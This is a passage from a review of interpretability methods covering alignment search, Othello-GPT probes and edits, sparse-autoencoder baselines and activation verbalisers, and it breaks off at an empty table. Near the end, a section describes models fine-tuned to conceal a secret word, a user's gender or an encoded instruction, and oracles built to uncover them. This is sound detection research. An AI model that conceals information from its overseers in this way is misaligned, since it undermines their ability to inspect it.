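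One test gave the model Qwen2.5-0.5B a film review containing the words "I cherished it" and asked for a verdict. Copying the whole activation at the verb in layer 10 had 9% of the effect of changing the input, but copying only its component along the learned direction had 86%. Holding the attention weights at their original values removed most of this difference, so copying the component had worked mainly by making later positions attend more to the verb.

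So a learned direction that outperforms the whole activation has not necessarily isolated the property more cleanly. Tanyel and Ayvaz propose always reporting the effect of copying the whole activation alongside that of copying the learned direction. Copying the whole activation requires no training, so the training objective cannot inflate its effect.

### Alignment maps that fit random networks

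Alignment search with a rotation can find only linear directions. Causal abstraction, the underlying theory, treats a network as an implementation of an algorithm if interventions on the algorithm's variables correspond to interventions on the network's activations, and this correspondence need not be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues therefore asked in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) what happens if researchers allow any reversible map instead of only rotations. They converted the activations into new coordinates, swapped some of these, and converted the result back.

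They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, such a map can align any network perfectly with any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations, which Nikolaou and colleagues proved for almost all transformers, even random ones. Another is that suitable activations can produce every possible output. Roughly speaking, the map can then identify the input from its activation, compute the algorithm's variables and store them in the new coordinates. After the swap, it only has to convert the result into an activation that produces the right output. The map does all the computation, much like the unlimited probe that Pimentel and colleagues considered.

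This also happens in practice. With nonlinear maps, Sutter and colleagues reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80% on an equality task with random networks, and 100% on the Mary and John task with language models that had random weights. They also aligned the Mary and John task with the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot solve it.

The result does not apply to linear maps, so restricting alignment search to rotations restores some of the test's value. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and a network that stores a variable nonlinearly would fail the test. Some problems also remain with linear maps, since the dormant pathways above were all linear. Tanyel and Ayvaz also quote Sutter and colleagues' observation that even a linear map sometimes scores higher than the network's own accuracy, and may therefore learn part of the task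 itself.

The complexity of the map may still be informative. Sutter and colleagues found that as a language model trained, simpler maps became enough for a perfect score. Comparing how complex a map must be for trained and random networks would resemble Voita and Titov's measure for probes, but there is no agreed way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy.

### Random directions and matched searches

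Restricting the map limits which explanations researchers can find, but they also need to know whether an edit works because of its direction or merely because it disturbs the network. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, tested this by changing the language in which models write. For each layer, Srivastav chose the principal component that best separated sentences in two languages, then added a multiple of it to the activations as the model wrote. The control used random directions with changes of the same size. The following are the shares of Chinese characters in the output of Qwen 3.5-2B after edits at layer 18:

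| Intended change | Language direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 0.994 | 0.027 |
| Chinese to English | 0.001 | 0.866 |

Without any edit, the share in the second case was 0.890, so the random direction hardly changed it. The language direction has a specific effect. But the control doesn't show that the model normally uses this direction to choose its language, because an edit can push activations well beyond their usual range. In the late layers, strong edits often made the text repetitive or otherwise broken.

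A random direction of the same length can also be too easy for the probe's direction to beat, because the output may hardly respond to most directions, or the activations may hardly vary along them. In interchange interventions, the size of the edit depends on how much the two inputs differ along the direction, so a random direction with little variation produces almost no change. Jiang avoided this problem in ablations by using random directions along which the activations varied as much as they did along the probe's direction.

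Even this control is too weak for directions from alignment search. The search looks for a direction that changes the output, so its result should beat directions that nobody optimised. A fairer control repeats the full search with random weights, in line with the null models of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The search by Makelov and colleagues also succeeded with random weights in the MLP layer, so the effect of the original direction was no evidence that the layer had learned to represent the position of the names.

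## The Othello board: every test applied to one case

Researchers have applied almost every kind of test described so far to one small network, Othello-GPT, which learned to continue games of Othello from lists of moves. They wanted to know whether it represents the board position internally, since the board never appears in its training data. The moves and the rules determine the position, so researchers always know what a probe should read.

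### Why the move list does not state the board

Othello starts with four discs in the centre of an 8-by-8 board. Black and white take turns placing a disc. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, along a row, column or diagonal. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour.

Suppose a game begins with D6, E6 and F6, where letters stand for rows and numbers for columns:

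| | D5 | E5 | E6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | white | black | empty |
| Black plays D6 | black | black | empty |
| White plays E6 | black | white | white |
| Black plays F6 | black | black | black |

White placed the disc on E6, but it is now black because black played F6 and trapped it between F6 and D6. If black had played F4 instead, E6 would have stayed white. A reader can tell from the move list which squares are occupied and, usually, who placed each disc. (The list does not mark when a player with no legal move misses a turn.) To know the colours, the reader has to work out which discs each move flipped, and that depends on the colours before the move.

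### A nonlinear probe finds the board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer with eight layers and 512-dimensional activations to predict the next move in Othello games. They trained one version on four fifths of a set of about 140,000 championship games, keeping the rest for validation, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, the move ranked as most likely was illegal 5.17% of the time for the championship version, 0.01% for the random-game version and 93.29% for an untrained network.

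To test whether the network had memorised games, the researchers trained it again without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Only 0.02% of its predictions were illegal, although none of the test sequences were in its training data.

Li and colleagues then trained one probe for each of the 64 squares to predict whether the square was black, white or empty. The lowest error rates across the layers, in percent, were as follows:

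| | Random games | Championship games | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 20.4 | 23.6 | 26.7 |
| Nonlinear probes | 1.7 | 9.4 | 25.4 |

At the layer where the nonlinear probes had an error rate of only 1.7% on the trained network, their error rate on the untrained network was 26.2%. The probes' hidden layer helped very little on the untrained network, so the probes could not work out the flips from whatever an untrained network preserves of the moves. But the trained network might keep a much cleaner record of the moves, which would make it easier for a probe, rather than the network, to work out the board. Jin and Rinard faced the same problem with their robot.

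### Editing one square

Li and colleagues next tested whether the network uses the board state that the probe reads. They used gradient descent to adjust the activation at the latest move until the probe's output for one square changed to a different state. Editing a single layer was not enough, because later layers take in information from earlier moves and restore the square's original state. The researchers therefore repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth on.

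For a new board with N legal moves, the researchers took the network's N most likely predictions and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. Judged by the new board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors per board before the edit and 0.12 after it. Each illegal prediction takes the place of a legal one and so counts as two errors, which means the network made about six wrong predictions per 100 boards after the edit.

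A second set of 1,000 tests used boards that no legal game can reach, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have memorised the legal moves for these boards.

The edits are good evidence because, unlike alignment search, the probe and the gradient descent used no information about which moves should become legal. Li and colleagues also edited each square in turn to find which ones affected the prediction of a given move. In the network trained on random games, these were almost exactly the squares that made that move legal.

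### "Mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white

Since the linear probes did so poorly, Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, reached a different conclusion by changing the labels. They called each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "theirs" if it belonged to the opponent. The best accuracies across the layers, in percent, were as follows:

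| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0 |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7 |
| Linear | Mine, theirs, empty | 99.6 |

The new labels describe the same board, but the relation between the two sets depends on whose turn it is:

| Player to move | Disc | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | black |
| Black | theirs | white |
| White | mine | white |
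| White | theirs | black |

If one direction in the activation stores "mine or theirs" and another stores whose turn it is, working out a disc's colour is the same toy problem of u and v, which only a nonlinear probe can solve. The linear black/white probe's 75% accuracy overstates how well it identified colour. Slightly under half of the squares are empty, and these are easy to recognise. If the probe got all of them right, it identified the colour of only about 54% of the discs, hardly better than guessing.

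The linear probe's failure therefore ruled out a linear representation of discs as black or white, but the network could still represent them linearly as the current player's or the opponent's. The nonlinear probe's success did not show which description the network used, because the probe could convert one into the other. A researcher who gets a poor result from a linear probe should ask which quantities the task requires. In Othello, whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player making it and which belong to the opponent.

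Being free to choose labels is also a risk, because someone who tries enough sets may find one that is easy to predict for uninteresting reasons. Nanda and colleagues had independent evidence for their labels, "mine" and "theirs". Some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, a separation that computing these labels would require. They also edited the network's representation of the board by adding a probe's direction to the activations at every layer. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors per board, compared with 0.12 for the nonlinear method. Removing a disc left 0.02, compared with 0.11.

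The new labels made it easier to trace parts of the computation. The "empty" direction points almost opposite to what the first attention layer adds when a player fills that square (cosine similarity −0.86). Other linear probes detected which discs the latest move had flipped. Subtracting the direction for one flipped disc reduced the prediction errors from 1.69 to 0.49, measured against the board without that flip.

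A network may not use the information a probe decodes, even when the probe has the right labels. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear probes for "mine" and "theirs" also work on a network with a single layer, but that only deeper networks use the board for their predictions.

### How much does the placement of discs explain?

The high accuracy might still come largely from information that the move list states outright. Garg measured this with predictors that receive summaries of the moves but never simulate a flip. The most detailed summary includes whether anyone has played on the square, which player did and how long ago. Garg also trained new probes on the original network:

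| Input | Black, white, empty | Mine, theirs, empty |
|---|---|---|
| Move number and position of the square | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| The same, plus the latest moves | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| The same, plus who placed the disc and when | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Activations, linear probe | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Activations, nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.98 |

The linear black/white probe scores below the placement baseline, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network computes flips. The linear mine/theirs probe closes 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. A perfect score is possible because the moves fully determine the board. The baseline is almost the same for both sets of labels, so a difference in how easily the labels can be predicted from the moves does not explain the mine/theirs probe's higher score.

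The nonlinear black/white probe recovers only 45% of the headroom. This probably understates what such a probe can do, because Garg trained on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than the original study used. The original study's error rate of 1.7% would correspond to about 91% of the headroom.

Garg notes that a baseline that approximated the flips would score higher, for instance by guessing that a disc has changed colour if the opponent has just played nearby. The result rules out the explanation that the probe reads only who placed each disc, but the network could still be estimating flips with many approximate rules.

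### Other networks and other rules

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven families of language models, including T5, Llama-2 and Mistral, on Othello. With the full set of random games, every model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, error rates were between 2.8% and 6.2%. Earlier training on ordinary text often made the models worse at Othello.

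Yuan and Søgaard looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's instead of probing for the board. The aligned activations were very similar, which they consider stronger evidence for a world model than the probing results. But they used activations from the last layer, just before the output. All the models learned to predict the same legal moves, so their last layers might be similar even if they reached those predictions in different ways.

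Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, changed the game itself. They trained transformers on pairs of games, each combining ordinary Othello with one of these variants:

- NoMidFlip flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped line.
- DelFlank removes trapped discs instead of flipping them, and allows any move next to one of the player's own discs.
- Iago keeps the ordinary rules but scrambles which token stands for which square.

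Linear probes trained on ordinary Othello could edit the board in NoMidFlip and DelFlank games nearly as well as probes trained on those games, even though the two sets of probe directions for DelFlank had a cosine similarity of only about 0.67. The networks apparently use much the same directions to represent the board under different rules.

For Iago, the directions were no more similar to the ordinary ones than random directions were (0.03). The best possible rotation of the activation space raised the similarity to 0.98. Random directions reached 0.68 after the same procedure, so the fitting accounts for much of the rise, but not all of it. In a more demanding test, Chawla and colleagues fitted a single rotation to activations from both games and applied it in the middle of new ordinary games. At every layer except the last, the network then predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost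 perfectly. The network therefore represents the board in the same way for both sets of tokens, apart from a rotation.

These variants would also allow a control like Jin and Rinard's reassigned commands. Researchers could take a network trained only on ordinary Othello and train a probe on it to predict the board that the same moves would produce under NoMidFlip.

### Structure shared between the probes

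The usual probes treat the board as 192 unrelated directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, instead gave each square s a vector r and each state c a vector f. Their probe scores a combination as

score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f꜀

where B is a matrix that the probe computes linearly from the activation. The vector for "mine" is therefore the same on every square. This probe reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 adjustable numbers, compared with 98,304 for the separate linear probes. The directions of the linear probes could also be recovered almost exactly from a full-sized version of it.

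Edits with the new probe left almost no errors, even when Lee and colleagues changed several squares at once. Ordinary linear probes did about as well, so the edits do not show that the network itself represents squares and states separately. Lee and colleagues also tried ten edit strengths for every test board, which makes a near-zero error easier to reach than with a single fixed strength.

### Neurons that follow local rules

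The probes and edits do not show how the network computes the board or chooses its moves. Some of its neurons (the hidden units of its MLP layers) follow simple rules about a few squares. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such neuron from earlier research. If the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This rule is often right, but it doesn't depend on whose discs are on B4 and C4. If B4 already belongs to the opponent, for example, playing A4 does not flip C4. Other parts of the network have to correct such mistakes.

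Singh and colleagues searched for rules automatically by fitting a decision tree to each neuron, which predicts the neuron's activity from the board, the latest move and the discs that move flipped, using at most four questions in a row. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. A typical rule is that a square is empty, its diagonal neighbour is "theirs" and the next square on that diagonal is "mine", which makes the empty square a legal move.

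They then switched off the neurons associated with one such pattern. If the rules are right, the network should stop predicting the move when this pattern makes it legal, but not when another pattern does. Outside the central 16 squares, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases with the target pattern and 0.8% of cases with another. The effect is specific but far from complete, so the network must have other ways to recognise most legal moves. But replacing the well-explained neurons with their decision trees kept the network's accuracy high.

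### Legal moves without a coherent board

A network can predict legal moves without tracking the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A model that has no information about the board and always gives every column the same probability predicts legal moves in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

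They therefore propose comparing longer continuations. Two move lists that lead to the same board should allow the same continuations, and lists that lead to different boards should eventually allow different ones. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) summarises the results for Othello. The network trained on championship games sometimes accepts a move after one opening but rejects it after another that leads to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The network trained on random games did not have these problems.

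The random-game network has weaknesses too. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it assigns to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. This is compatible with the original error rate of 0.01%, because that rate measures only how often the network's most likely move is illegal.

Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the network's predictions were often correct at an earlier layer than the one where their probes first read all 64 squares correctly. By then, most of the remaining empty squares are likely to be legal moves, so the network may use a shortcut. It still responds to the board, though, since edits late in the game left an average of only 0.11 errors.

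Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what Othello networks carry over to new tasks. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned the networks on a few examples and examined their predictions for other move lists. The networks tended to group boards by their legal next moves rather than by the full board. The test does not depend on whether the discs are called black or "mine", because it uses only whether two boards are the same. But fine-tuning may mostly use the last layers, which need only the legal moves, so the result does not contradict the evidence that the middle layers represent the full board.

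### Would a collection of local rules pass?

The probes and edits test whether the network represents the board and uses it, but not whether it has a compact method for computing the board. Suppose the network has no general procedure for flipping discs, only thousands of rules like the one about A4, which together nearly always produce the right board. A linear probe would still read the board correctly, and it would beat the placement baseline because the rules do compute flips. Edits would also work, because the neurons that detect legal moves would respond to the edited board.

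Nanda and colleagues point out that updating the board one move at a time would take as many layers as a game has moves, up to 60, while this network has eight. The network may therefore have to compute the effects of many moves in parallel, which many local rules could do.

A general procedure would handle any pattern of discs, while a collection of local rules might fail on patterns that were rare in training. The edits to unreachable boards are only a limited test of this difference. They changed a single square, so most of the lines of discs on those boards probably also occur in ordinary games.

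Whether the network has a "world model" therefore depends on the definition. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) require that a simple function, such as a linear probe, can recover the state of the world from the activations, that no equally simple function can recover it from the input or output, and that this representation affects what the network does. They do not require the network to simulate the effects of actions. By this standard, the network trained on random games has a world model of the board, at least approximately. They add that the network also relies on brittle heuristics, so the world model explains only part of its behaviour.

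Vafa, Chen and colleagues use a different standard, which requires only that the network's continuations fit the rules. A lookup table could meet this standard for a small game such as noughts and crosses, although few people would say that it models the game. Conversely, a network could represent the board accurately in its activations and still make mistakes when using that representation.

Neither standard supports broad claims about understanding. The computer scientist Andrew Ng took the Othello work as support for the conclusion that "LLMs build world models". *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026), which discusses his statement, accepts that the network uses a representation of the board but argues that a system can use one model well without being able to acquire another.

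| Test | Result | Rival explanation it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a quarter of the game tree in training | 0.02% illegal predictions | The network memorised whole games |
| Nonlinear probes on an untrained network | 26.2% errors, against 1.7% after training | The architecture and the probe alone produce the score |
| Baseline that ignores flips | 0.81, against 0.99 for the linear mine/theirs probe | The probe reads only who placed each disc |
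| Editing one square | Errors fall from 2.68 to 0.12 | The network ignores the board the probe reads |
| Editing towards unreachable boards | Errors fall from 2.59 to 0.06 | The network recalls the legal moves of familiar boards |
| Seven model families | Each below 0.1% illegal predictions | Only one architecture can learn the task |
| Scrambled tokens | Similarity of 0.98 after rotation, against 0.68 for random directions | The representation depends on particular tokens |
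| Switching off neurons for one pattern | Move nearly eliminated in 7.7% of cases, against 0.8% for other patterns | The neurons promote the move whatever makes it legal |
| Different move lists that lead to the same board | The championship network treats them differently | None, because the network failed the test |

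## Testing sparse autoencoders and tools that describe activations in words

To train a probe, researchers have to choose a property in advance, but two newer kinds of tool don't require this. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into features without using labels, and a verbaliser is a language model that describes another model's activations in words. Their results can mislead for the same reasons as a probe's, because the tool may have produced the result itself instead of finding it in the network, or the input may already contain the answer.

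### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

If a network stores features in superposition but only a few are active at a time, a sparse autoencoder may be able to separate the overlapping features. Its encoder converts the activation h into a long list of numbers z, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function f, for example ReLU, sets many entries to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one learned feature, and the matching entry of z determines how much of that direction to add. Training minimises

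loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ × (sum of the entries of z)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty. Suppose the decoder has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). The autoencoder can rebuild the activation exactly from 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, at a penalty of 7λ, or from 5 times the third, at a penalty of 5λ. Training favours the third direction because its penalty is lower. If the network stores two features that were both active, the autoencoder has merged them, even though the reconstruction error is zero.

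Some newer designs limit the number of active features directly. TopK keeps only the k largest entries of z for each activation, while BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch, so some activations can use more features than others.

### Recovering features that researchers planted

Researchers often treat good reconstruction as evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features and made each activation a weighted sum of about 20 of them. They trained four autoencoder designs, each with 3,200 learned features and a target of 20 active at a time to match the artificial data.

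When all the true features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any learned direction. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the features.

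In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about three per million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for just over half of all appearances. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the features, and someone looking for a rare feature would probably not find it.

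### Partly random autoencoders on real activations

For real language models, nobody has a list of the true features. Korznikov and colleagues therefore built null models in which part of the autoencoder stays random:

- With a frozen decoder, the features' directions stay random and only the encoder learns.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at or above 0.8.
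- With a frozen encoder, the weights that determine which inputs activate a feature stay random, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

They trained these on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features and about 160 active at a time. To measure interpretability, they had one language model describe a feature from texts that activated it, and another use the description to predict which of 100 new texts would activate it. For sparse probing, they picked the single feature that best separated two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and trained a probe on it. For editing, they copied feature values from one input to another, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as its language.

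The best baseline scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained BatchTopK autoencoder. It scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. However, no single baseline achieved all three results:

| BatchTopK autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
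| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The baselines are also not entirely random. The soft-frozen decoder's directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting points, but this still allows a component of up to 0.6 along a perpendicular direction, so they can tilt towards real features. Raising the minimum similarity to 0.95 reduces that component to at most 0.31, and the scores fall only to 0.64 for probing and 0.68 for editing, so most of the performance does not depend on the tilt.

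The encoder learns freely in both decoder baselines, and the interpretability and probing scores depend only on when a feature is active. These baselines show that a feature can have a nearly arbitrary direction and still respond to a recognisable kind of text. The frozen encoder is a stricter null model for these two tests. It does much worse on interpretability, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7, but its probing score of 0.64 is still well above chance. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with any concept by accident.

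The editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The frozen decoder scored 0.55, barely better than that. In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B, even the fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so we can conclude little from the baselines' similar scores there. The soft-frozen decoder's result at layer 12 is the clearest case of a baseline matching a trained autoencoder.

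### What the benchmarks can detect

When a partly random autoencoder scores nearly as well as a trained one, either training achieved little or the test cannot detect what it achieved. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined the tests themselves, using artificial activations made from 16,384 known features. Many of these features form hierarchies, unlike those used by Korznikov and colleagues. In a hierarchy, a specific feature can be active only if a more general one is.

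Chanin trained 35 autoencoders of five designs and measured how closely their learned directions matched the true ones. A good benchmark should rank the autoencoders in the same order. These are the rank correlations between the benchmark scores and the true match, where N is the number of learned features that the test uses or deletes:

| Benchmark | Small N | Large N |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing for one known feature | 0.70 (N = 1) | 0.49 (N = 16) |
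| Targeted probe perturbation | −0.03 (N = 10) | 0.60 (N = 500) |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.65 (N = 10) | −0.64 (N = 500) |

Targeted probe perturbation deletes the N features most important to one probe and checks whether other probes still work. Spurious correlation removal trains a probe on biased data, then deletes N features to remove the bias. Chanin built a perfect autoencoder from the true features, and it scored below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders on spurious correlation removal, even at N = 10. On Gemma-2-2B, scores on both benchmarks declined during training when N was 500. Chanin recommends against using either benchmark.

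Sparse probing did better, but it can miss real differences between autoencoders. With 16 features, nearly every autoencoder scored above 99%, although their true match ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. On a real autoencoder for the same layer of Gemma, Chanin found that one-feature probing scores from two single runs must differ by at least 0.035 to be distinguishable from noise. Korznikov and colleagues' trained autoencoder and best baseline differed by only 0.03. In their probing results, averaged over three runs, the trained autoencoder was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons across models, layers and baselines. Training therefore helps, but the benchmark shows the benefit only weakly. Chanin could not check the interpretability and editing tests in this way, because they require natural language.

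Researchers can also judge sparse autoencoders by comparing them with simpler tools on a practical task. Chanin cites a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues in which probes on autoencoder features did worse than plain logistic regression on the activations. This held when training data were scarce, when some labels were wrong, and when the test data differed from the training data. These are the conditions in which one might expect cleaner features to help most.

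Searching thousands of features for ones that predict a label creates the same multiple-comparisons problem as in the dead salmon study, because some features will match the label by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with knockoffs, which are artificial features with the same correlations as the real ones but no additional information about the label. Of the 512 most active features in a small language model, 129 beat their knockoffs by enough to count as predictors of sentiment. The other 383 may encode something else. The method aims to keep the expected share of false positives among the selected features at or below 10%, but this guarantee relies on modelling the features as Gaussian, which is a poor fit because their values are often exactly zero.

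### The case for sparse autoencoders

The comparison with logistic regression covers only tasks for which researchers already have labels. Supporters of sparse autoencoders can fairly argue that the method is most useful for suggesting properties that nobody thought to label, which a supervised probe cannot do. The random baselines matter more for this use, because a researcher with no labels to check against has to rely on how convincing a feature looks.

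A second reply is that features may be meaningful in groups even if individual ones are not. Korznikov and colleagues answer that researchers label and edit features individually, so being meaningful only in groups would undermine the features' main use. They also report that when probes used five features, the best baseline trailed the trained autoencoder by only 3% to 8%. In the table above, though, the gap grows from 0.03 with one feature to 0.05 with five, and the soft-frozen decoder falls behind by 0.13. Training seems to improve groups of features more than it improves the best single feature.

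Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not of the method in general. They suggest that an architecture would provide better evidence of real features if it clearly outperformed all three baselines. Researchers continue to develop the method, and Der, Kamath and Thompson called it "a valuable tool" in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026).

### How a language model can read activations

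A verbaliser has to take in an activation, which is a list of numbers, as if it were text. The simplest method, Patchscopes, copies an activation from the target model into a second run of a language model, where the prompt contains a question about the activation. Latent Interpretation Tuning instead trains the model that receives the activation to answer such questions.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this training to many kinds of questions. Their activation oracle is a copy of the target model with extra fine-tuning. Its prompt contains the number of the layer, a row of placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether the text is positive. After one of the oracle's first layers, they add one target activation v at each placeholder, rescaled to the length of the oracle's own activation h:

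h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

For instance, if h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 20), the rescaled target activation is (0, 5) and the result is (3, 9). Rescaling keeps only the direction of the target activation, so activations from different layers are added at a similar scale. Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples. Some were questions about hidden instructions given to the target model, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest required the oracle to predict the words before or after the activations.

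Such training needs correct answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoided most of that need by using reconstruction, as sparse autoencoders do, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A natural language autoencoder has a verbaliser that turns an activation into a description and a reconstructor that turns the description back into an activation. They started with a phase of training on example descriptions, then trained both parts together, rewarding the verbaliser when the reconstructed activation was close to the original. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a shorter account of the method, the descriptions became more informative as the reconstruction improved.

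### Input text and borrowed knowledge

Suppose the target model processes "United States", and a verbaliser that receives the resulting activation outputs text naming the dollar as the country's currency. The target may have retrieved the currency. Alternatively, the verbaliser may have identified the country from the activation and retrieved the currency from its own training.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether verbalisers report privileged information, meaning information that is available from a model's internal states but not from its text. Their first test, like Garg's floor, measured what a language model could answer from the input text alone. On six kinds of facts, including currencies and athletes' sports, the average accuracies were as follows:

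| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Latent Interpretation Tuning | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Neither verbaliser beat the text-only baseline on average, so a high score on these questions isn't evidence of privileged information. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and had a language model answer the questions from the reconstruction. This did about as well as Latent Interpretation Tuning, or better, on four of the six kinds of facts. The activations therefore contained enough of the text for a verbaliser to answer without learning anything else about the target.

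To separate the target's knowledge from the verbaliser's, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the target on biographies of invented people. In one version, a person's attributes fitted the associations of the name. In the second, they shuffled the attributes among the people, and in the third, both the names and the attributes were made up. The verbaliser then had to give each person's country:

| Attributes | Text only | Patchscopes | Latent Interpretation Tuning |
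|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the name | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Made up | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The verbaliser succeeded only when the name itself suggested the country. When it read a model trained on shuffled facts, its answers matched the original attributes better than the ones the model had learned. Li and colleagues then taught made-up facts to the verbaliser but not to the target. A verbaliser that reported only the target's knowledge should have scored zero, but Latent Interpretation Tuning scored between 0.12 and 0.45 on the six attributes. Lucky guesses may account for part of this, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but all of these answers came from the verbaliser rather than the target.

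Another possible cause of the zeros in the table is that a verbaliser can hardly name a made-up country it has never encountered. The facts may also be hard to read from these activations by any method. In a related experiment with ten or fewer values per attribute, a linear probe trained on the target's activations scored only 0.18 to 0.38.

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with shuffled attributes, using their more broadly trained oracles. Accuracy averaged about 14% on three open models, compared with 5% for an untrained verbaliser. On Claude Haiku 3.5, it reached 35%. The oracles had never seen activations from the fine-tuned models, so some of the information must have come from the activations. Still, the open models answered more than 80% of such questions when asked directly.

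### Secret words planted by fine-tuning

A secret word makes a cleaner test because neither the prompt nor the verbaliser's general knowledge reveals it. As with Pando's decision rules, the researchers know the answer because they planted it. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B, each fine-tuned to give hints about one word, such as "moon", without ever writing it. Their oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. They also tested models that hide the user's gender or an encoded instruction. On one of the three tasks, a method that used only the model's text output beat the oracle.

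Text can give away a secret word even if the word never appears in it. An oracle that reconstructed the hint "it shines at night" could guess "moon" without reading the secret. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) prevented this by taking activations only from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any hints. It used the same prompts for 20 different words, so an oracle without activations could be right at most 5% of the time. Over 6,000 trials each, four oracles named the correct word 22% to 43% of the time, which is strong evidence that they read something from the activations.

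### Confidence in the answers

An oracle that is right 22% to 43% of the time could still be useful if researchers knew which answers to trust. Torrielli and colleagues compared five measures of confidence. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so it is zero if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. AUROC measures how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The ranges cover the four oracles:

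| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
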